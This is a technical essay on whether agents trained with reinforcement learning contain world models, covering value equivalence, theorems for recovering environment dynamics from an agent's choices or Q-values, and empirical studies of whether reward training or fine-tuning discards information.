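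The five cell functions also connect value equivalence to bisimulation. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that an abstraction is a bisimulation exactly when every function that is constant within each class stays constant within each class after a Bellman update. The five cells meet this condition, but the three classes based on optimal value do not, because they merge cells 1 and 5. Moving "right" takes the agent from cell 1 to cell 2 but leaves it in cell 5, so one update gives the two merged cells different numbers.

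Real agents have too many states for a designer to list a function for each. Grimm and colleagues suggest using the features from which the agent computes its values. If the value function is a weighted sum of fixed features, a model that is value equivalent for those features is as good as the true model for that agent, because the agent can't represent any value function for which the two models would give different results. This remains true under a new reward if the same features can express the new values. If no feature depends on the lamp, the model can be wrong about the lamp, but the agent couldn't represent the value of a lit lamp even with a correct model.

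It isn't clear how rich MuZero's set is. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues noted that MuZero, unlike the related systems they compared it with, trains on many policies and many functions, because it predicts a distribution over values and a probability for each action. They suggested these might come close to covering everything planning needs, which might explain MuZero's strong performance. That was a conjecture, and their proof a year later covers only one policy. Because MuZero's functions all come from one reward, they could cover everything that planning for that reward needs and still leave out the lamp. A second reward adds its own value functions. In the corridor, each one that isn't a combination of the constant and the functions already in the set removes another 30 dimensions when the model has to get it right under all three actions.

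## How many goals are enough to determine the dynamics

A model that must serve enough different goals should have to be accurate about the environment, and theorems from 2025 and 2026 establish how many goals are enough. The answer depends on whether an observer can see only the agent's actions or also its Q-values.

### When the goal arrives late

The informal argument goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control systems. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator Of A System Must Be A Model Of That System", where a regulator is any device that keeps an outcome steady in spite of disturbances. The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because it only shows that a regulator which makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. *General agents contain world models* points out that even a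 policy that picks the same action in every state is deterministic.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (John Wentworth, 2021) repairs the theorem by changing the problem. In this version, which readers nicknamed the "gooder regulator" theorem, the regulator records an observation and receives its goal only later, when the observation itself is no longer available. The record therefore has to contain whatever information any of the possible goals might need.

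Suppose one person looks into the corridor and writes a note, and a second person, who has only the note, then receives a goal. The note can omit the lamp if the goal is always about reaching a cell, but not if the goal might be "lamp on". If the first person didn't see the lamp clearly, the note should give the probability that it is lit, because for some goals the best action at 60% differs from the best action at 80%. When the set of possible goals is rich enough, the shortest note that never makes the second person's choices worse contains the whole probability distribution over states. Wentworth describes this as an information bottleneck that forces the use of a model.

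This is a good argument for keeping information when goals are uncertain, but an agent trained on one reward already has a fixed goal when it learns what to record. The argument also concerns the current state, not the transition kernel. Its conclusion depends on a set-up that includes a record whose contents we can examine. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* cautions that the 1970 theorem and simpler repairs of it help to characterise a regulator's behaviour but reveal nothing about its internal structure.

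### Reading the transition kernel from choices

In *General agents contain world models* (also cited as *General agents need world models*), Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result about the transition kernel itself. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and never randomises.

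A goal in this framework is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to cell 1, choose 'right' there, and be in cell 2 at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth $n$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

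To extract a transition probability, an observer offers the agent a choice between two bets, and a competent agent takes the one it is more likely to win. For example, the floor of cell 1 might be slippery in a corridor where nothing ends the episode, so that "right" takes the agent to cell 2 with some probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. The agent will try "right" in cell 1 ten times, returning to the cell whenever it gets through. Its first action indicates its bet, with "left" meaning that it will get through at most $k$ times and "toggle" meaning more than $k$.

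The observer repeats the question with increasing values of $k$. The agent starts with "toggle" when $k$ is low and with "left" when $k$ is high, and the switch marks the median number of successes. If $p$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so a perfect agent switches at $k = 7$ and the observer estimates 7/10. Any $p$ between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. An agent with a failure rate of one half could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, which makes the estimate less precise. More attempts improve the precision, but each one adds two subgoals to the depth.

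Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability $\hat p$ is at most

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.075. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same bound at depth 901. So even a poor agent must have accurate information about the environment if it achieves that rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be larger than the probability itself. For a transition with probability 0.01, the first agent's bound is about 0.015, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

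They tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from random exploration. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error of the recovered kernel still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is now the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%.

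The theorem does not cover agents that look only one step ahead, and a second theorem shows that no procedure can recover even partial bounds on the transition probabilities from the choices of an optimal one-step agent. A one-step choice reveals at most a ranking, for example that "right" is likelier than "left" to lead to cell 2. That ranking is the same whether the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1. Deeper goals also reveal the size of the probabilities, because the agent has to compare a count of successes with a threshold.

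Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and agents that randomise. Randomising makes extraction harder. An agent that chooses its bet by tossing a coin, then carries out the attempts properly, succeeds half the time whatever $p$ is. Since that is at least half of the best possible success rate, the agent meets the competence condition with $\delta = 0.5$ although its choices reveal nothing about $p$. The theorem for randomising agents therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Cifuentes also needs less generality from the agent, because the new proof replaces the original bets, which lump together every possible order of successes and failures, with goals that have only two alternatives. The error falls as $\log n / n$.

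None of this shows that training on one reward produces a model. The goals that reveal what "toggle" does are about the lamp ("toggle in cell 1 and find the lamp lit"), and an agent trained only to reach the middle cell is not competent at them. The number of goals is also large. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* gives it as the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 30,000 for the ten-state corridor at depth 100.

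### Solving the Bellman equation for the kernel

Q-values carry more information than choices because they are numbers rather than rankings. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (June 2026), ask what an observer can recover from the Q-values of an agent trained on several goals. Ordinary Q-learning tries to solve the Bellman equation for Q-values in a given environment, whereas their method, P-learning, starts from the Q-values and tries to solve it for a transition kernel.

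For each goal $g$ and each state $s'$ in which the agent might arrive, define

$$M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma\,V(s',g)$$

This is the worth of arriving in $s'$, counting the reward on arrival and the discounted value of what follows. A Q-value is the average worth of the places an action can lead to. If $M$ is written as a matrix with one row for each goal and one column for each state, the Bellman equation for a given state and action becomes a system of linear equations:

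$$M\,p(\cdot \mid s,a) = Q(s,a)$$

The observer knows $Q$ and can compute $M$ from the Q-values, the policy and the reward functions. The unknowns are the probabilities in $p$, one per state, and each goal gives one equation.

The difference between what Q-values and choices reveal about the dynamics is clearest for one-step agents. If the discount factor is zero and the agent has one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there, then $M$ is the identity matrix and each Q-value is a transition probability. The Q-values therefore contain the entire transition kernel, although the choices based on them do not determine it.

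In a small environment P-learning starts from a guess $p_0$ and repeatedly corrects it in proportion to the error in the Bellman equation:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k - \alpha\,M^\top\left(M p_k - Q\right)$$

If the step size $\alpha$ is small enough, this converges to

$$p_\infty = M^{+}Q + (I - M^{+}M)\,p_0$$

where $M^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix without one can have. The second term is the part of the initial guess that the Q-values can't correct. It disappears if $M$ has as many independent rows as there are states.

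With the corridor's original reward, that second term accounts for nearly all of the extracted model. Suppose the guess for "right" from cell 1 gives each of the ten states a probability of 0.1. The average worth under this guess is 0.884 and the Q-value is 0.9, so P-learning raises the ten probabilities to between 0.1016 and 0.1020 and stops. The Bellman equation now holds exactly, but the extracted model still doesn't show where "right" leads. (The probabilities also add up to slightly more than 1, which a variant of the algorithm prevents.) In larger environments the model is a neural network. P-learning trains it on next states drawn from the network itself, so the training needs no data from the environment.

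### Generic rewards and special rewards

In a deterministic environment the observer needs far fewer goals, because each action leads to exactly one state. The Q-values for an action must then equal one column of $M$, and the observer only has to find the column that matches. This works whenever no two columns are the same. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal is enough for almost every reward function, meaning that if the reward for each state were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of drawing a reward function that fails would be zero.

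The corridor's reward is one of the special cases, because many states have the same value on arrival. The table shows what happens if every state also gives a small reward, drawn at random between 0 and 0.01, each time the agent enters it.

| Cell | Worth on arrival, original reward | Small reward added, dark / lit | New worth, dark | New worth, lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.005 / 0.001 | 0.8194 | 0.8177 |
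| 2 | 0.9 | 0.004 / 0.002 | 0.9049 | 0.9074 |
| 3 (end) | 1 | 0.001 / 0.006 | 1.0010 | 1.0060 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.007 / 0.003 | 0.9079 | 0.9084 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.008 / 0.004 | 0.8251 | 0.8216 |

Under the original reward, "right" from cell 1 has a Q-value of 0.9, which is consistent with four possible next states: cells 2 and 4, each with the lamp dark or lit. With the small rewards, "right" from cell 1 with the lamp dark has a Q-value of 0.9049, which is consistent only with cell 2 with the lamp dark. "Toggle" in that same starting state has a Q-value of 0.9074, which shows that toggling lights the lamp and leaves the agent in place. The small rewards don't change the best action in any state.

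So one reward can reveal the whole environment, but only because a generic reward differs slightly between a lit lamp and a dark one. This is consistent with the earlier result that a model may ignore whatever the reward does not depend on, because a generic reward depends on everything. The rewards that people write are seldom generic, since they are typically zero in most states and depend on a few variables. Letcher and colleagues note that their conclusion need not hold for families such as indicator rewards, which are 1 in a target state and 0 elsewhere. It does hold for almost every bell-shaped reward, which is higher the closer the agent is to a target point, provided that every state has its own position in space. For the corridor, that would mean giving the lamp its own coordinate, so the reward would again depend on the lamp.

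Recovering this information also requires very precise Q-values. The two closest entries in the table differ by 0.0005. The proof guarantees correct matching if each Q-value is accurate to within that gap divided by $2(1+\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the number of actions. With three actions, that is about 0.00007. Once errors reach half the gap, or 0.00025, no method can guarantee the right answer in every environment with such a gap. Telling cell 1 from cell 2 under the original reward is much easier because they differ in worth by 0.09.

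### Random outcomes need more goals

If an action has several possible outcomes, its Q-value is an average over them, so different outcome probabilities can give the same Q-value. Suppose the small rewards stay, but cell 1 is slippery when the lamp is dark, so that "right" succeeds 70% of the time. Arriving in cell 1 in the dark is now worth 0.788, and "right" there has a Q-value of $0.7 \times 0.905 + 0.3 \times 0.788 = 0.870$. A model in which, 68% of the time, "right" sends the agent to cell 4 with the lamp lit, and otherwise leaves it in cell 1, also gives 0.870.

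For environments like this, Letcher and colleagues require at least as many goals as states. The kernel is then unique for almost every set of reward functions. It is also usually unique if the goals span the states, meaning that their reward functions, written as lists of numbers, include as many linearly independent lists as there are states. One indicator goal for each state is enough to span them. Spanning goals can still fail to determine the kernel for an unlucky combination of policy and discount factor. In the paper's three-state example, the equations lose their unique solution only at $\gamma = 1/\sqrt 2$.

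In the corridor, goals that depend only on the cell never span the ten states. If the agent's policies also ignore the lamp, the columns of $M$ for lit and dark states are identical.

Fewer goals are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. With at most $N$ outcomes per action, $N-1$ generic goals are enough to determine the probabilities if the observer knows which outcomes are possible, and $2N-1$ are enough if the observer doesn't. In the slippery corridor, $N$ is 2, so one goal is enough in the first case and three in the second.

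Letcher and colleagues show that Q-values for a single goal do not in general provide the extra equations, even when they are collected for many policies or many discount factors. For example, an action might lead to one of three rooms, which the agent can never leave and which give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step. In one environment, the three rooms are equally likely. In another, the action always leads to the room with a reward of 2. The average reward at every future step is the same in both environments, so the Q-values are equal for every policy and every discount factor. A second goal that gives a reward only in the first room would distinguish the two environments.

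### What the experiments recovered

Letcher and colleagues tested the theory on Q-networks trained in several environments, with ten random seeds each. They extracted a model from each network, planned in that model for goals the agent had never trained on, and ran the resulting policy in the real environment.

In three versions of FourRooms, the 68-cell grid, the unseen goals were to reach a target cell, avoid certain unsafe cells, or both. In the windy version, a move goes in the intended direction half the time and sideways otherwise. In the teleporting version, four cells send the agent to a random cell in the diagonally opposite room.

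| Version | Training goals | Return on unseen goals | What the extraction method had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | 1 | optimal | one outcome per action, random penalty on every cell |
| windy | 4 | within about 1% of optimal | a list of five possible next cells for each cell |
| teleporting | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal | the list of all 68 cells |

The first result confirms the theorem about generic rewards but shouldn't be read as a result about ordinary ones, because the researchers subtracted a random amount between 0 and 1 from every cell's reward, which could be as large as the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The windy result also matches the theory, which calls for four goals when there are five possible outcomes. The teleporting result is better than the theory, which guarantees recovery only with 68 goals. This may be partly because moves are deterministic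 in all but four cells, which leaves less to determine.

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state, the joint angles and their speeds, is continuous, and in this case the theory requires infinitely many goals that cover every dimension of the state. The agent trained on only four, each a target position for the fingertip. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies planned in the model were close to optimal for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out as any in training, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. The values for the last two goals are not weighted sums of the training values, so a method that only combines training values in this way could not have produced them.

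Bad Q-values can still give a good model, perhaps partly because the Bellman equation tests whether values are consistent with one another. On a step without reward, it requires the Q-value to equal the discount factor times the value of the next state, and this equality still holds if all the values are too low by the same factor. Scaling the values this way would raise the Q-value error without changing which next state best satisfies the equation.

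The success with joint speeds may not be evidence that information about the lamp would survive training too. An arm's speed determines where its fingertip will be a moment later, so the value of a position goal depends on speed even though the reward does not. In the corridor, neither the reward nor movement depends on the lamp. Letcher and colleagues hypothesize that agents trained on a few goals about some of the variables tend to encode accurate dynamics for all "dependent" variables, a wording that leaves out the lamp.

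In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. An agent trained on four positions yielded a model with a normalised error of 0.0067. The researchers report that the model also supported planning to reach a target speed, to climb the hill gently, and to find the shorter route to either of two positions. A second agent, trained on four speeds, yielded almost the same model, and the two were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

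Finally, they trained Q-networks of 42 different sizes on Reacher's four goals. Networks that earned more reward on those goals gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. Their return on the training goals also had a 0.95 correlation with their return on unseen goals. Because all of these networks trained on the same goals, the results show that better value estimates give better extracted models, but not that improving on a single reward would preserve variables that aren't needed for that reward.

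### How much the extractor contributes

P-learning starts with a good deal of information that doesn't come from the agent, so the claim that an agent "encodes" a world model needs some care. It has the list of possible states, or the coordinates that describe them, and the reward function for every goal. In the corridor, the list already includes the lamp, and the reward functions help identify each state by its worth. The agent supplies numbers that, combined with this information, indicate which state each action leads to. Letcher and colleagues are explicit about this in their theory, where the Q-values, policies and rewards together are equivalent to the kernel.

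The extractor's design also helps. In the two continuous environments, the researchers built the model network to predict the current state plus a correction, and initialised it so that the correction was small. This is sensible for physical systems, but it means that even an untrained extractor predicts almost no movement, which is nearly correct over one step.

This makes the MountainCar error hard to interpret. The car moves at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 long. For states sampled evenly, a model in which the car never moves would have a squared position error of about 0.006 times the variance in position. If the researchers normalised by that variance, their error of 0.0067 is about the same as the motionless model's. The close agreement between the two MountainCar models is also hard to interpret, because both came from the same extractor with the same settings. Any errors they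 share may come from the extractor rather than the agents.

The planning results are much harder to dismiss, because a planner can't find a route up a hill using a model in which the car never moves. The Reacher networks provide a partial control. The extraction settings were the same for every network, so if the model's accuracy came entirely from the extractor, its error would not have depended on how good the agent was. The agents therefore contribute information about the dynamics, but how much is uncertain.

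### If the latent state has already merged states

The Q-networks in these experiments received the full state as input, not a learned latent state like MuZero's. If an encoder gives the same vector to lit and dark states, every value computed from that vector is the same for both, so no processing of the values can tell the states apart.

The theorem about generic rewards concerns exact Q-values, which do depend on the lamp when the small random rewards are included. But an encoder that ignores the lamp can still predict every Q-value in the corridor to within 0.0025, and the best action does not depend on the lamp. Merging the states barely hurts the agent's performance, so training pressure to keep them apart is weak. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a trained encoder will merge them, which has to be tested empirically.

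Extraction from such an agent can also fail without any sign of error. Suppose the agent ignores the lamp and predicts the average of the lit and dark values. Its Q-value for "right" from cell 1 is 0.90615. The extractor, which still has the reward for each state, uses the agent's predictions to compute the value of arriving in cell 4 with the lamp lit, and also gets exactly 0.90615. Because the two values match, it outputs that "right" takes the agent from cell 1 to cell 4 and lights the lamp, which is impossible in the real corridor.

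Extracting the information correctly would not make it usable to the agent itself. P-learning uses the agent's values to build a separate model over environment states, outside the agent. MuZero's search uses only its own latent dynamics, which could be inaccurate even if an accurate kernel were extracted from the value head. Richens and colleagues qualify their theorem in the same way, since it proves that a policy encodes a world model but not that the agent plans with it.

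## Whether training removes information the reward does not need

An encoder can merge the lit and dark states of the corridor and predict almost as well, but training won't necessarily make it do so. A loss allows a model to discard a variable if this doesn't increase the loss, but the model is under pressure to discard it only if something in training favors removing it. The theory of value equivalence shows only that a model is allowed to discard the lamp's state, since a network that keeps it can achieve the same loss as one that doesn't.

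### Where pressure could come from

The prediction error itself creates some pressure to remove information the reward does not need. A newly initialised network gives slightly different predictions when the lamp is lit and when it is dark, and these differences are errors if the reward doesn't depend on the lamp. Suppose the encoder records the lamp in one latent entry as $w\ell$, where $\ell$ is $+1$ when the lamp is lit and $-1$ when it is dark, and the value head multiplies that entry by $u$. If the lamp is lit half the time, independently of everything else, this entry adds $(wu)^2$ to the average squared error.

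Training can remove this error by shrinking either number. Gradient descent with very small steps changes both and keeps $w^2 - u^2$ constant. If $w$ starts at 1 and $u$ at 0.5, training ends with $u = 0$ and $w \approx 0.87$. The latent state still records the lamp, but the value head no longer responds to it. If the starting values are swapped, $w$ goes to 0 and the lamp disappears from the latent state. The loss is the same in both cases, so the random starting point determines whether the information survives.

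Regularisation, such as the penalty $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ in MuZero's loss, also pushes weights towards zero. In the first case above, once $u$ is zero, the prediction error no longer depends on $w$, and only the penalty changes $w$. Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then multiplies $w$ by $1 - 2\eta c$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $c = 0.0001$, it takes about 350,000 steps to halve $w$. A probe can still read the lamp after that by multiplying the entry by two. The lamp becomes unreadable only when the entry is so small that noise or rounding hides it.

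There are at least three other possible sources of pressure:

- Limited capacity. If the latent state has no room to spare, the model can only represent a useful variable better by representing another one worse.
- Competition between features. If two variables predict the reward equally well, the network may learn one of them first. Little error then remains to train the other.
- Overwriting. Variables share parameters, so updates that improve the reward prediction can damage structure that no part of the loss maintains. When a network loses earlier skills in this way while it trains on new data, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

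How strong these pressures are depends on the network, the data and the length of training, so the question is mostly an empirical one.

### The Othello exchange

An exchange on the forum LessWrong from around 2023 includes the case that reward training will remove irrelevant information, along with the main objections. It took place in the comments on Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, which showed that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board internally. One reader responded to a remark that a model trained to be good at Othello seemed to have a much worse world model. As a remedy, the reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing its weights, and then training extra layers on top to play well.

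Another commenter expected this to fail in the limit of full training, for three reasons:

1. Othello has no chance events and no hidden information, so all models trained to win it must converge on the same optimal solution.
2. Once they converge, they are value equivalent, and they ignore any part of the board that doesn't affect the reward.
3. It makes no difference where the irrelevant knowledge comes from. A network could get it from frozen layers or directly as an input, and full training would still lead it to disregard that knowledge.

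The commenter illustrated this with a version of Othello in which the first player can press a button labelled "win". The optimal agent presses the button and learns nothing else about the game.

The second premise is the weakest. Even if all fully trained models are value equivalent, the complete model of Othello is too, so convergence alone doesn't require a network to ignore anything. The button example has the same gap. It shows that an agent with no knowledge of Othello doesn't need to acquire any, but an agent that already understood Othello would also press the button, and nothing in the example would remove its understanding. The third premise is more convincing if it is about which information the network uses. Frozen layers don't change, so the board would remain readable in them, but the layers above might choose moves without using it.

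Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the argument. He asked for convergence results that apply to networks this expressive, and for a reason why it wouldn't matter that training in practice stops early. He pointed out that many different parameter settings can produce the same optimal policy, and that some might use a world model while others use heuristics. He thought it was better to ask which internal structures training tends to produce from a given starting network, and he doubted that convergence results could answer that. The example with $w$ and $u$ supports this last point, because both runs converge to the same predictions but only one retains information about the lamp.

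The commenter conceded that, outside simple problems like Othello, most agents would not converge fully and would retain traces of their initial world models. The commenter gave the example of a robot controlled by GPT-5, then a hypothetical future model. Training would probably never remove most of the model's information about the world, the commenter argued, because the model had too much capacity for major forgetting to occur and its earlier training had favoured keeping abilities in reserve.

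But the commenter expected small models distilled from large ones to lose, or never learn, much more of the knowledge that didn't affect value. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, for instance to control a robot quickly. The commenter compared distilled models to chess endgame databases, which play perfectly but contain no concepts of chess. The missing knowledge would matter for interpretability, the study of what networks represent internally. A safety team might want to inspect a model's understanding of the world, or use that understanding to add safety criteria that the original reward left out. This could work on the large model but fail on the distilled one, because the distilled model would lack the parts of the world model that the team needed.

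The commenter offered no experiment on distillation. The prediction is plausible when the small network starts from scratch and only has to match the large one's actions. But the small network should learn more about the environment if it has to match the large one's Q-values, since these carry more information about the environment than actions do.

Turner and the commenter still disagreed about early stopping and about whether an agent "wants" reward. The commenter called early stopping a gimmick and said that anyone who wanted to prevent forgetting could simply add a reconstruction loss. Turner answered that early stopping is the normal case, because training language models to convergence wastes computation and developers don't do it. On the second point, Turner thought the word "agent" blurred the difference between the learning process and the network it produces. The commenter replied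 that a tree search plainly does optimise reward, and Turner agreed. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* carries a note dated 18 September 2023 that limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model. This excludes MuZero, which searches. However, a search can maximise predicted reward whether or not its latent state includes the lamp.

According to the commenter, the stronger Othello player had apparently discarded much of its world model. This is weak evidence of discarding, because the comparison is between two different networks and doesn't show that the stronger player ever had a good representation of the board.

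### Irrelevant features in trained networks

A better test measures the same variables in a network before and after training. Hermann and Lampinen did this with image classifiers in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained each network to classify them by one of these features. They then froze the trained networks, along with untrained ones, and fitted linear probes for all three features in each.

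The untrained networks already contained a lot of readable information. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, one of the two network designs. In a second set of pictures, where a large letter was made up of small copies of another letter, probes on the same layer identified each letter with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% by chance. Training made the target feature more readable, unless it was already at the maximum. It made the other features less readable, but probes could still identify them with above-chance accuracy.

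Training therefore suppressed the irrelevant features in these networks to some extent, but had not fully removed them after 90 passes through the data. They were hardest to read near the output, though this was partly true before training as well. The last layers before the output were also narrow in AlexNet, and for the three-feature pictures Hermann and Lampinen had cut them to 29 units each. They leave open how layer width affects what a network represents. The suppression might be weaker in a latent state with thousands of entries.

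Their results on competition between features are more worrying for new goals. When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented one much better than the other. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how readable the features were before training. Sometimes the less well represented feature became less readable than it was in the untrained network. In some cases an easy feature that predicted the label only moderately well suppressed a harder one that predicted it better.

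A model can lose information about a variable during training even if the variable is relevant to the reward. Suppose a light above cell 3 is on exactly when the agent is in that cell. A model could predict the reward from the light alone and represent poorly whether the agent is in cell 3. It would then fail at a new goal that depended on that position if the light was switched off.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) builds on these experiments with simpler shapes and textures, and adds tasks that depend on relations between objects. The networks in all of these experiments learned from labelled examples rather than reward, so the results show that deep networks are subject to such pressures on what they represent, but not how strong those pressures are in a world model.

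Researchers disagree about whether deep networks generally remove irrelevant information. Hermann and Lampinen cite theoretical work by Shwartz and colleagues suggesting that networks compress this information away as they learn, but note that others have disputed how general the effect is. They also cite studies that decoded irrelevant features from networks trained on natural images. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as compression. If $w$ in the earlier example has shrunk to 0.001, information about the lamp is fully present in the exact latent state but is lost if the researcher rounds each entry to two decimal places before measuring.

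Value learning may also push a network to lose information, because the targets change as the agent's policy improves. In 2022, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney described a resulting "capacity loss", where the network becomes less able to fit new targets. A related problem is rank collapse, where the latent vectors for different states come to vary in only a few directions. If one of the lost directions recorded the lamp's state, the collapse removes that information. But a network can also lose directions that held nothing useful, so a fall in rank doesn't by itself show which variables were lost.

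### Pretrained language models under a narrow reward

The concession about GPT-5 can now be tested, because developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train pretrained language models further on a narrow task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) is the most detailed study. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. It also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

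For comparison, they trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates a fixed set of correct answers. They ran dozens of models with different settings and compared runs that had reached similar performance on the new task. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

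Reinforcement learning left the earlier abilities nearly unchanged as performance on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a large loss. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. Similarity to the original model, where 1 means identical, was 0.94 for the models trained with reinforcement learning and 0.56 for the fine-tuned ones. This makes it less likely that the benchmark scores reflect only a change in answer format.

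So a reward that doesn't require general knowledge need not remove it. Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's behaviour on the new task. Their measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is an input from the new task $\tau$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

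Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it learns from the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the second and fourth are correct. Reinforcement learning samples answers and makes the correct ones more likely. In the idealised case, the two correct answers keep their original proportions and end at about 0.86 and 0.14. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always give the fourth answer would move all the probability to that answer. Both resulting models are always right, but the fine-tuned one is much further from the original model (a divergence of 3.0, against 1.05).

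These figures use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$. The proof that reinforcement learning finds the nearest fully successful policy also uses this direction, but it relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

The researchers tested the explanation on a problem small enough to train a network to full convergence. A three-layer network first learned from 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Over hundreds of runs, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and the change in its internal activations explained a little over half. In the large language models, the divergence explained 71%.

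Supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen to minimize the model's divergence from the original caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the model diverges, and that reward training has no special protective effect.

The commenter's reason for the concession was that large models have too much capacity for major forgetting. When the researchers repeated the supervised chemistry training with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping those abilities. The researchers didn't compare model sizes under reinforcement learning, and much larger models remain untested. Overall, the results support the commenter's conclusion about pretrained models more than the reason given for it.

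Other work from the same period mostly agrees about reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, with equal or better performance on the target task, and they too attribute this to learning from the model's own outputs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training a model on several domains in sequence, argues that knowledge persists if it remains relevant to the reward. It adds that forgetting can still occur when two rewards conflict, for instance when one favours short answers and the other detailed reasoning.

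*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) reports the opposite outcome. In this method, one language model learns to act and also follows instructions to evaluate and revise actions. The developers trained the model to act but relied on prompts for parts of the evaluation and revision. As training continued, the model got worse at following those instructions, and in every run the training score eventually fell to zero. The developers stopped training before the problem became noticeable. They also describe adding a penalty that keeps the model's evaluations and revisions close to the original model's.

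This is a clear case of overwriting, and the lost ability mattered to the reward, because the score collapsed without it. An ability can affect the reward and still decay if no part of the training maintains it. The method learns partly from stored data as well as the model's current outputs, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study this type of reinforcement learning. MuZero also trains on stored games, but it starts from random weights, so it has no pretrained knowledge to preserve. Good retention in language models is therefore not evidence that MuZero acquires knowledge its reward doesn't need.

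The case also shows that stopping training early can preserve the information. Turner was right that training usually ends before convergence, but this protects the information only if developers don't train the model further.

Most of these studies measure forgetting by performance, so an ability the model still has but doesn't show can look lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a different prompt can restore a lost capability, and that brief training on a few old examples can undo some forgetting. We therefore can't tell from accuracy at a single moment whether the knowledge is gone. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, even at high learning rates. The loss then covers the old material too, so the model is trained to retain it.

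### A world model that remembers and a policy that forgets

Replay is also central to *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), which studies an explicit world model. Nijjer trained DreamerV3 agents on four small grid-world tasks, one after another. The agents kept all their past experience in a buffer, and the world model continued to train on it. Nijjer then tested the world model separately from the actor, the network that chooses actions. Each experiment used three random seeds.

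After the fourth task, the agents had kept three of the skills but largely lost one, crossing a grid past obstacles. Their average returns on that task had fallen to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6. But their world models' reward predictions still distinguished successful steps in the task from unrewarded ones. Nijjer measured the gap between the average predictions for the two kinds of step. The final gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times the gap just after the agents had learned the task.

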